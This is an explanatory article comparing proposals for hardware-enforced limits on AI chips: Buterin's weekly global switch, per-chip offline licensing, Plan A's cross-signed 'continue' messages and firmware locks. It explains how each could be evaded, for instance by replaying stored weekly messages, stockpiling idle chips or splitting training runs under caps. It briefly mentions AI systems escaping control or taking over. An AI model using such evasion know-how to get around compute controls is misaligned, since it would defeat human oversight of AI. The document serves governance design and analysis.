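# Stopping all AI chips at once or limiting what each may do: global authorization and granular hardware limits compared

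## AI chips, clusters and the two ways of limiting them

AI chips are data-centre processors made for training and running large AI models. A developer needs thousands of them to build a leading model, so researchers have proposed building restrictions into the chips that would let governments or international bodies slow AI development, or halt it in an emergency. One proposal, the global switch, would make every covered chip in the world depend on the same periodic permission, and all of them would stop if nobody issued it. The alternative, granular limits, would restrict particular chips, groups of chips or kinds of work and leave everything else running.

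Much of the disagreement arises because one AI chip can do many jobs. A chip that helps train a more capable model one month can transcribe medical notes the next. A global switch stops both kinds of work, so it does not need to distinguish between them. A granular limit can restrict the training and still allow the transcription, but only if there is a reliable way to tell them apart.

### What counts as an AI chip

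*AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, covers dedicated AI processors from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These firms account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Phones and laptops can also run small AI models, but proposals for hardware limits mostly exclude them, as US export controls on AI chips have mostly excluded consumer hardware. However, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that consumer chips could become powerful enough for the uses that the export controls aimed to prevent.

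Researchers use "compute" to mean computing work or capacity, and they count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100, by comparing the peak number of operations each can perform. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

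By this measure the designers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts about 16 million of them in operation, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to around 6 million in use by five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI). The ranges around those medians are wide, but most AI chips still seem to have been in use outside the laboratories whose models cause the most concern. A switch that covered all AI chips would stop that other work as well.

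### Clusters, training and inference

Training produces a model by using chips to process a huge amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers step by step. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes more arithmetic than any single chip could finish. A 2023 US government order, which a later administration revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for one model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the pace of an H100, would take 10^11 seconds, or some 3,200 years, to do that much. Twenty thousand such chips could finish in 58 days if none had to wait for another.

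In practice, chips working on the same run have to wait for one another, because each handles a share of the data or a slice of the model and they must keep combining their results before the run can go on. Developers therefore join them into a cluster, a group that can work on one task. The links between the chips are called the interconnect, and a slow one can hold back the whole run however fast the chips are.

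Clusters of this kind are large industrial facilities. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a 20,000-chip H100 cluster announced by Amazon's cloud division would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Fleets have grown a great deal since then. OpenAI reports that its total capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by researchers who advocate a pause, estimates that a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train models well beyond OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

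Sastry and colleagues thought that inference, or running a trained model, might take only a few dozen chips for a single copy, though a popular service needs thousands because so many people use it at once. They judged that inference took the majority of all AI compute, based partly on older company estimates such as Amazon's figure of 90% of its workload. Epoch AI found a different balance at OpenAI, which divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and used more for research and development in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A limit on only the largest training runs would therefore leave much research untouched, while a global switch would also cut off a service with around a billion users.

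A rival plan relies on the distinction between training and inference. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such a chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. Because the restriction is part of the chip's design, nobody would have to keep granting or withholding permission. But training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, observed in his essay *d/acc* that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were moving costs from training to inference.

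### Why regulators look to hardware

Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

The concentration of chipmaking in a few companies is probably what matters most to anyone who wants to change how chips work. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. If these companies agreed to build a new circuit, or their governments required it, nearly all new high-end chips would include it.

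AI chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and measure their speed and memory. The data centres that house them may cover several football fields and need special power connections and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A chip's owner can also stop other people from using it, whereas a published algorithm is hard to take back. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

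An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds one still does not know what it is computing. Developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. Compute is also only a rough indicator of danger. Buterin cited DeepSeek v3 as evidence that thresholds based on cost go out of date quickly. The Chinese model came close to the best of its day on a reported training budget of $6 million.

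Existing rules also depend heavily on trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Export controls have a similar weakness, since they govern the sale of a chip but give the seller's government no way to confirm who uses it afterwards, or for what. This is the main argument for a mechanism inside the chip, which would keep working after the sale.

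### How a chip recognises a permission

A chip that stops working without permission has to distinguish genuine permission from forged permission, and the proposals use digital signatures to do this. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. RSA, an encryption method, can also produce signatures, and its arithmetic can be demonstrated with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator.

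Suppose an authority wants to send a chip the message "run until 14 December", and a publicly known rule turns this text into the number 4. The authority's secret key is 7. It raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The chip contains the public key, 3 and 33. It raises the signature to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the number for the message, so the chip keeps running.

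Now the chip's owner changes the date to 21 December, and the rule turns the new text into 5. The old signature still leads to 4, so the chip rejects the message. A valid signature for 5 would be 14, but the owner needs the secret key to calculate it. With numbers this small, the owner could find 14 by trial and error, or factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret key. Real RSA keys use a number several hundred digits long in place of 33, and nobody has published a way to factor a well-chosen number of that size in a useful time with existing computers.

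The chip in this example stores no secret. A thief who took it apart would learn only the public key, which can't be used to sign messages, although this doesn't prevent someone from altering the chip to skip the check. If the signed message contains only a date, it authorizes every chip that receives a copy. Adding a serial number limits it to one chip, so the authority can renew some chips and refuse others. Engineers call such a signed message a licence, and it can expire on a certain day or after a certain amount of compute.

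### One switch and four finer limits

The global switch uses the simplest kind of licence, a signed message that is renewed regularly. Because the message names no particular chip, the signatories can only authorize all covered chips or none. Buterin proposed a version renewed weekly.

The granular limits work on different parts of the system:

- A cluster cap restricts how many chips can work together on one task.
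- An interconnect cap restricts the speed of the links between chips, on the theory that large training runs need faster links than most other work.
- Workload attestation means that a chip produces a signed statement about the software it ran or the work it did, which an outsider can check.
- Usage reporting means that a chip counts its operations and sends the total to a regulator or an inspector.

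Attestation and reporting give a regulator evidence but do not stop anything by themselves, so someone then has to decide what to do. A regulator could also combine the limits, for example by letting a cluster exceed its cap only when its chips attest to an approved task.

### Four tests for comparing them

Abuse is the most political of the four tests. Whoever holds the signing keys has power over an expensive and strategically important resource, and might use that power to cut off a rival or extract concessions. Having chips report to a regulator carries a related risk, because the regulator's store of commercially sensitive data would attract spies.

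Verification concerns what rival states could confirm for themselves. China would want to know that a chip designed in California contained the agreed mechanism and no hidden one, and the United States would want the same assurance about chips made in China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thought that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together before they could trust that neither held secret "backdoors". Some checks could use equipment outside the chip, such as tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on network links.

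A third test is engineering, which covers what companies would have to design, how well it would resist tampering by a motivated owner with a laboratory, and how long it would take to spread through the world's stock of chips. Experts disagree widely on these questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recorded estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check on one another, and they ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

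The last test is which dangers a mechanism could reduce. The dangers include a race between states to train ever larger models, an AI system that escapes its operators' control, and a small group that uses a finished model to help design a biological weapon. A cap on cluster size might slow the race but do nothing about the small group if the model it wants runs on a few dozen chips.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

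Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reported that companies could turn off individual servers but that no single button could shut off AI. The article also described a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would need a licence to operate. Versions of the technology are already available, though the think tank said engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to evade them.

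The term "kill switch" now covers much more than chips. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies it to any system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes believed to be causing harm, as refineries and chemical plants have long been able to do. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, uses the term in this broader sense. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

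Chip tracking is much closer to becoming law in the United States. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

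## A single authorization for every chip

Vitalik Buterin described the global switch in *d/acc: one year later*, an essay published on his blog on 5 January 2025. Haig writes in *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* that "d/acc" stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people, without concentrating power.

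A switch that could stop most of the world's AI chips fits poorly with that philosophy. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reported that his first choice was to hold the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible. He would favour the hardware pause only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

### Three signatures a week

The proposal covers only industrial hardware, in practice AI chips in data centres. Each covered chip would contain a small trusted component that holds the public keys of three major international bodies. Once a week, each body would sign a message such as "all chips may run until 14 December". The component would check the signatures and let the chip run for another week only if all three were valid. Buterin named no candidates for the three bodies, but at least one would have to be free of military ties.

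All three bodies have to agree every week for the chips to keep running, so any one of them can cause a pause by doing nothing. Under a two-out-of-three rule, two bodies with military ties could keep the chips running over the third's objections. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but the drawback is that each body has a veto.

The scheme also stops chips by letting a permission expire rather than by sending an order to stop. An owner could block an order by unplugging the network cable, but a disconnected chip would still stop when its permission expired.

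The drawback is a delay of up to a week. If the three bodies sign on Monday and a crisis begins on Tuesday, every chip can still run for six days. A shorter period would cut the delay but would make an accidental stoppage more likely, for instance when one signer's office loses power. Buterin saw some value in the inconvenience of a weekly renewal because it would make people resist any attempt to extend the scheme to their own laptops.

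### Why nobody could authorize one chip alone

Suppose the three bodies have begun a pause, and a defence ministry asks them to exempt its data centre. Because the authorization doesn't specify a chip, any they sign for the ministry will also work on every other covered chip worldwide.

They could still try to give the ministry a signed message in secret. The message and its three signatures would be shorter than a short email, so anyone who saw them could copy and share them, and one leak would be enough to restart the world's chips. But armed forces keep other short secrets, including the codes that authorize nuclear weapons, and a ministry might well keep this one for a few months.

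Buterin suggested an optional safeguard against secret permissions. The chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers store and that no single party can easily alter. The proof would be a short piece of mathematics that the chip could check without downloading the record. A secret permission would then be useless, because a chip would accept only signatures that everyone else could already copy. The all-or-nothing property seems considerably weaker without this safeguard, so it probably shouldn't be optional.

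The guarantee covers only chips that contain the component and hold the same three keys. A government could order a batch of chips without the component for its armed forces, or write an exemption into the law that makes the component compulsory. Buterin thought that random inspections could verify compliance, but the guarantee would then depend on checks at factories and data centres as well as on the signatures.

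### What would stop and what would still run

Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He called it a "soft" pause because some computing would continue. Consumer devices would still run small models, and AI chips made before the mandate or located in countries outside the scheme would keep working. He accepted these gaps because closing them would mean putting controls into private laptops and coercing small countries. Nearly everything else would stop, including finished models doing harmless work.

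By Epoch AI's figures, about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. A 90% cut would have left 1.6 million, and a 99% cut would have left 160,000. This is only a rough guide to how much might remain, since the count leaves out consumer devices and the stock of chips has grown since.

How dangerous a remainder of 160,000 chips would be depends on where they are. If they were scattered among universities and small companies, they couldn't easily work on one task. In a single data centre, they could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US order, in about a week if none had to wait for another. Buterin's target is a percentage of the world total, so it doesn't account for how concentrated the remaining chips are. A pause that missed one large site could reach 99% and still leave that site's owner with an enormous advantage over everyone else.

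The switch also could not cut compute by 90% until locked chips provided at least 90% of it, and replacing the older chips would take years.

### The case for a blunt rule

One of Buterin's two main reasons for preferring such a crude instrument to a rule about dangerous models was that thresholds based on training cost go out of date, as he thought DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o1 had shown. A global switch needs no definition of a dangerous model, because it cuts off compute for both training and inference, whatever methods developers use.

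Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. They would keep a threshold but have an expert panel meet regularly to revise it, tightening the limit if a new model matched the performance of earlier ones with less compute. They note that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. They would not let tests of dangerous capabilities trigger a pause directly, because such tests can miss unknown risks. They want a substantial safety margin even when the tests are used only to adjust the threshold.

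The choice between these approaches depends on which kind of decision institutions make better. A panel that revises a threshold makes many small decisions and can correct its mistakes, but it has to keep up with a fast-moving industry. The signatories of a global switch make the same routine decision every week until they have to decide whether to stop the chips, which would shut down hospitals' software and much of the technology industry. They must be willing to do this on uncertain evidence, though they don't have to define a dangerous model in advance.

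His other reason was political. A government that ordered a pause by law could also grant exemptions, and the armed forces would be among the first to ask. Exempting one country's military would give its rivals a strong reason to exempt theirs, and the pause would then not cover some of the users that other countries fear most. If the signature names no device, the signatories cannot exempt anyone, whether a military or a hospital.

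He also objected to the philosophy behind export controls, under which a country trusts its own side and restricts the other. If the world had to limit computing, he thought it better to limit everyone equally.

In December 2025 Buterin said he would prefer a capability to pause over a ban on building new data centres. A ban would burden developers immediately and stop compute from growing, but existing chips would keep running. A pause capability would burden developers little until someone used it, and it would become more powerful as locked chips replaced unlocked ones. Meanwhile, the world would keep accumulating chips. If the switch then failed, or the signatories hesitated too long, AI developers would have more compute than a ban would have allowed them.

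### A button made of individual licences

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a compute threshold. This aim is narrower than a general stop, although the name makes the proposal sound like Buterin's. They would combine several hardware limits with chip registers, customer checks, export controls and production quotas. Co-author Joep Meindertsma belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

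Offline licensing, as they call it, is the part closest to Buterin's switch. A national regulator or a treaty body would give each chip a budget of operations. The chip would count its operations and shut down, or slow down severely, when it had used up the budget. Its operator would then have to ask for a new licence, which could arrive over a network or on a physical device such as a memory stick, so the scheme could also cover data centres with no internet connection. The regulator could approve most requests automatically and refuse the rest, for example if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country or its owner had come under new export controls.

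The paper's commercial precedent is Intel's "On Demand" programme, which lets Intel activate extra features on its Xeon processors after a customer has bought them. Customers want those features, so they have little reason to bypass the mechanism that delivers them. But an AI developer whose licence the regulator had refused would have a strong reason to forge one, a risk the paper acknowledges.

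Unlike a weekly permission, a budget of operations also runs out with use rather than with time. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 6 × 10^20 in a week. If the regulator granted that amount and then stopped renewing licences, a chip working at full speed would stop after one week and a chip working at half speed after two. An unused chip would keep its whole budget, so an owner who expected a pause could stockpile idle chips and start them once everyone else had stopped. An expiry date would prevent this, and the paper allows for licences limited by time as well as by use.

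A single chip also cannot detect the size of the project it is contributing to. A week's budget for each of 20,000 chips adds up to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the 10^25 that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible initial ceiling for a training run. They recognise that a developer could also split a large run into pieces that each stay under a cap, and suggest adding limits on cluster size or a central licence server to catch this. Without such additions, the regulator would have to decide based on who was asking and what they said they were doing.

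This discretion separates the paper's design from a global switch. The regulator could halt all licensed chips by refusing every request, but it could also stop one AI laboratory while letting hospitals, or a favoured laboratory, continue. Buterin's signatories cannot make such exceptions.

### Chips that need a rival's permission

Plan A uses the same basic technique to let two hostile powers hold each other to a deal. The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

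*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, describes how the two governments would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, locating the existing ones and moving them to data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

The countries would then restrain progress in AI software while continuing to build more chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, explains why this is dangerous. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times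 faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". In Forethought's description, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres.

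The messages and the bombs back each other up. Forethought warns that a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips beforehand, leaving the other country to rely on physical attack. Buterin's proposal does not include physical attack as a backup.

Speed is another difficulty. Forethought thinks that even a few days' delay in detecting or responding to a violation could be fatal, because the cheating country might finish its intelligence explosion first or smuggle out its models before losing its chips. On that view, Buterin's weekly renewal would be much too slow for 2040. The chips in Plan A would need new messages every day or perhaps every hour, and any interruption in communications between the two countries could stop their AI systems.

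Forethought worries most about whether a government would go through with destroying the other side's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Mutual destruction would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%, but China's stored reserves, which would be safe from attack, are only about a tenth of America's. China would therefore need to believe that a race posed an unacceptable risk of AI systems taking over, and to keep believing it through changes of leadership.

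This objection seems weaker against the messages than against the bombs. A country that withholds messages for three days destroys nothing and can restart its rival's chips after the dispute. It could therefore respond to a suspicious reading without being certain of a violation. But the rival could withhold its own messages in return. Both economies would by then depend heavily on AI, so even a short stoppage would be expensive.

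Forethought expects that if Europe caught up and became a third power, its data centres would have to be divided between sites near the United States and sites near China, and neither country could destroy all of them alone. Here too the messages are more adaptable, because European chips could require one from Washington and one from Beijing. But each additional signer would be another government that could stop Europe's chips for reasons unrelated to the deal.

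*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, criticizes the plan for detailing how to make computing visible and how to destroy it but including almost nothing about how the parties would make decisions. Buterin's essay likewise specifies how the three bodies would withhold permission, but not what evidence should persuade them to do so.

### Who signs, and for which chips

All three designs rely on a chip that checks signed messages against the public keys it holds. They differ mainly in whose keys the chip holds and what the messages cover.

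| Design | Who signs | What one permission covers | What one refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's global switch | Three international bodies, all of which must sign | Every covered chip, for a week | Every covered chip |
| Offline licensing, from Al Ramiah and colleagues | A national regulator or treaty body | One chip, up to a limit of operations or time | That chip |
| Plan A's "continue" messages, as Forethought describes them | The rival power | The other power's chips | The other power's chips, and probably the refuser's own after retaliation |

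Small changes to the signed message turn one design into another. If Buterin's signatories add a serial number, they can grant exemptions. If they also replace the date with a number of operations, the result is the Pause Button paper's compute budget. In Plan A, the message names a country instead of a serial number, and the rival government signs it with its own key in place of the three international ones.

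The design would become a global switch again if every chip in both countries needed the same message, signed by both governments. Either government could then stop all the chips, including its own, by refusing to sign. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that under Plan A the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time, a description that would also fit this version. With a single shared message, a government could not punish its rival without immediately suffering the same stoppage. This would discourage frivolous refusals, but it might also discourage justified ones.

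Because the designs are so similar, a chip built for one could be used for another. Buterin's all-or-nothing rule holds only as long as the chips reject any message that contains a serial number. If the manufacturer could change the accepted format after the sale, the signatories could later grant exemptions. An inspector would therefore have to check whether a chip contains the component and which keys and formats it accepts.

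Both could be fixed permanently when the chip is made to prevent this. But if one of the three bodies then lost its secret key or ceased to exist, nobody could produce the third signature again, and every covered chip in the world would stop for good. The designers would therefore need a procedure for replacing a key, and whoever controlled it could take over the switch.

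## How a chip is made to stop without a licence

A chip under a global switch and a chip with its own licence can contain almost the same lock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the lock's main parts, following Offline Licensing, a scheme that RAND, a US research institute, proposed in January 2024. Besides the licence, the chip needs a meter to count its work and a throttle to slow or stop that work.

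Existing hardware has similar parts. AI chips count their operations so that programmers can find out why a program is slow, and many computers won't start unless the manufacturer has signed their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. But users can reset the existing counters, and much of the engineering difficulty comes from the licence's need for a meter that even the chip's owner can't reset.

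### One renewal, step by step

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how a chip gets and renews a licence. When the chip powers on, its allowance is zero and the lock blocks essential circuits. The chip generates a random number, which its owner forwards to the licence issuer. If the issuer approves, it signs the number with a secret key and sends back the signature, which serves as the licence. The chip checks the signature against the public key in its circuits and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the lock blocks the circuits again until another licence arrives. Each licence adds to whatever allowance is left, so the owner can renew early to avoid an interruption.

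The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Suppose the chip uses the pocket-calculator keys from the RSA example and generates 5. The valid signature is 14, as before, and the public key turns it back into 5, so the chip accepts the licence. For the next renewal the chip generates 9. If the owner tries the old licence again, the public key still turns 14 into 5, so the chip rejects it. The valid signature is now 15, and with keys of a realistic size only the issuer could work that out.

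In practice, the random numbers would be 128 bits long (up to 39 digits). Petrie considered a million chips with 1,000 locks each, with each lock renewing its licence twice a day for five years. He estimated about a 1 in 10^25 chance that a new number would match one the issuer had already signed. His assumptions give 3.7 trillion licences, a tenth of the total he used, so a match is even less likely than he estimated.

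### How long a licence lasts

Suppose a licence allows 10^21 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would use it up in about 11.5 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of that speed.

A training run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 such chips would use up five licences per chip. The regulator would have four chances to halt the run after it had started, but might wait up to eleven and a half days for the next chance, or longer if the chips were running slowly. Smaller licences would shorten the wait but increase the paperwork.

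Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) instead proposes counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step. All AI chips can count them, and a chip often has several clocks, so it could compare their readings to detect tampering. The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last a little under seven days if the clock ticks 1.7 billion times a second. Light work uses cycles about as fast as heavy work, so this licence is closer to a time limit than a budget of operations is, although a chip uses no cycles while it is switched off.

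A regulator could also meter electricity or the data a chip exchanges with its memory or other chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that these meters would affect different kinds of work. A meter on the links between chips would mostly ration jobs that many chips share, such as large training runs, and would hardly affect a chip working alone.

When the allowance runs out, Petrie's design would halt the chip, while RAND's would slow it to about 1% of its performance. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would do the work of 200, and the run that took 58 days with a licence would take about 16 years. If every AI chip in the world had this fallback and lost its licence, their combined performance would fall by about 99%, the top of the range that Buterin wanted from a global pause. The remaining 1% would be spread across the world's data centres in proportion to their size, so no owner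 would be left with one large site at full strength.

The fallback might keep a hospital's transcription software running, slowly, but it might also let a small group keep using a dangerous model that had already been trained. A trained model can run on a few dozen full-speed chips, and a few thousand slowed chips would have about the same capacity.

In both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses whatever remains of its allowance when it powers off, so a power cut penalizes even an honest owner. If the electricity fails on the second day of an eleven-day licence, the rest of the licence is lost and the chip can't restart until it has another. Keeping the balance through a power cut would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't, which is much harder to protect than a record that only grows.

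### Why the lock stops by default

As with Buterin's switch, an owner can't keep a licensed chip running by disconnecting it. Petrie chose an expiring licence for this reason. This matters most for smuggled chips, which may be in an unknown place and shielded from radio signals, because the regulator doesn't have to find them to stop them. To keep them running, a smuggler has to apply for licences under a false identity, and if an inspector visits the supposed owner and finds chips missing, the regulator can stop licensing them.

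The chip can enforce this rule without any outside connection between renewals. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, people periodically decide whether to sign a new licence, while the hardware counts every operation against the current one. People still judge whether the AI has done harm, because a circuit can count operations but can't assess their consequences.

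Because the chips stop by default, any breakdown in the licensing system also stops them. Petrie suggests making each licence valid for several days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. He also suggests planning for licences to be delivered by satellite or courier.

Losing the secret signing key would be far worse than losing a connection. In Petrie's design the public key is part of the circuit, so the chips would stop for good if every copy of the secret key disappeared, as would chips under a global switch with permanent keys. He therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. But each backup could be stolen, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences.

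To limit the damage if the key were stolen, Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate to use it, and would give different batches of chips different keys. Shared control suits a global switch, and Buterin's version already needs three signatures. Separate keys would conflict with a global switch because the signatories could renew chips made in 2028, for example, and let those made in 2029 stop. A government whose armed forces had bought the renewed batch would then be exempt from the shutdown.

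### Reusing a message meant for every chip

A reply to a random number works only on the chip that generated the number, even if the reply contains no serial number. This suits a regulator who wants to cut off one stolen chip. It would defeat the purpose of a global switch, because the signatories could make exceptions for individual chips. They would also have to produce trillions of signatures by Petrie's calculation, compared with 780 over five years for a global switch that needs three a week.

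A single message sent to every chip therefore needs some other protection against reuse, or a chip could run forever on one week's permission. O'Gara and colleagues discuss two suitable components. A secure real-time clock keeps the date and time. A monotonic counter stores a value that can only go up and isn't lost when the power is off. They discuss these components for ordinary licences, so what follows about a global message is inferred from how the components work.

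If the chip has a secure clock, the lock compares the current date with the expiry date in the message. If the chip has only a counter, each weekly message would carry a number, and the lock would accept a message only if its number was higher than the last one's. The lock would then let the chip run for a week's worth of clock cycles.

The counter stops an owner from using the same message twice on the same chip, but not from saving messages for later. The weekly messages would be public, so anyone could keep a complete set. Suppose an owner puts some chips in storage and a worldwide pause begins a year later. The owner could then switch them on and enter the past year's 52 messages one at a time, in order. The lock would accept them all because each has a higher number than the one before, and the chips would run for a year during the pause. The optional blockchain safeguard in Buterin's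 proposal wouldn't prevent this, because the old messages did appear on the blockchain. Owners couldn't save up replies in the same way if each reply had to answer a random number the chip had just generated.

A secure clock would close the gap, so the global switch probably needs one. The clock would have to keep good time for years inside a machine whose owner might benefit from slowing it down. O'Gara and colleagues want it to resist temperature changes and interference with its power supply, and they suggest putting a battery in the chip's enclosure to keep security components running during shipping and storage.

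If the battery failed, the chip would lose the date. The lock could take the date from the next signed message and use a counter to reject any message older than the last one it had accepted. But a chip that had been in storage for a year would still accept a message from eleven months ago, which would leave a small loophole in the pause. Keeping such a chip off until an official had reset its clock in person would be safer, but it would give the official a small power to make exceptions by reviving some chips and refusing others.

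One advantage of a global message is that the chip only receives data. In the random-number design, each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes at every renewal, and Petrie acknowledges that this may worry owners of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet. Encrypted data look like random numbers, so a guard checking the outgoing file couldn't easily tell whether it also contained trade secrets.

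### A module, a firmware update or thousands of small locks

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, the chip had a current one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as a software company renews a product key. CNAS cites the on-chip security that keeps unauthorized applications off iPhones as a similar technology already in wide use.

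RAND's Offline Licensing came out in the same month and focuses more than CNAS on what the licence should measure, while CNAS focuses more on the module, which could also enforce other rules. Both proposals would have one well-protected part of the chip control the rest, which makes that part the obvious target for anyone who wants to remove the lock.

Petrie's 2024 design tries to do without new hardware. The manufacturer would add the lock to the chip's firmware, and could send it to chips that customers had already bought. The lock doesn't have to recognise what a chip is working on, so Petrie thought it would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. He listed three hardware features that the chip must already have:

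- Firmware verification makes the chip refuse any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, so an owner can't write a version without the lock.
- Rollback protection makes it refuse old versions, because the firmware from before the update is genuine, has the manufacturer's signature and contains no lock.
- Protected memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner can't rewrite, stores the chip's identity number and a record of the licences it has used.

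Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has all three, but they don't show how much of the protected memory is free. The firmware design needs this memory to record the number of each licence the chip uses, so that the chip accepts only higher numbers afterwards. The chip would keep the record by burning tiny fuses that it can never restore, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and burned one for each licence, it could accept 100 licences in its life. Over five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and a regulator who decided to stop the chip might have to wait that long. A chip without enough fuses could instead send a random number every time it started up, as in the later design, but it would need to contact the regulator more often.

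Owners could also hoard numbered licences and use them to run their chips after the regulator had stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that, before granting new licences, regulators ask for a signed statement from the chip that it has used its previous ones.

The main weakness of the firmware lock is that it relies on hardware not designed to resist its owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a licence of this kind as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though security cameras and other ways of exposing tampering might help. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could succeed, but thinks they might need costly equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. He saw the firmware as a stopgap. The same licences and issuing office could serve a stronger lock in later chips.

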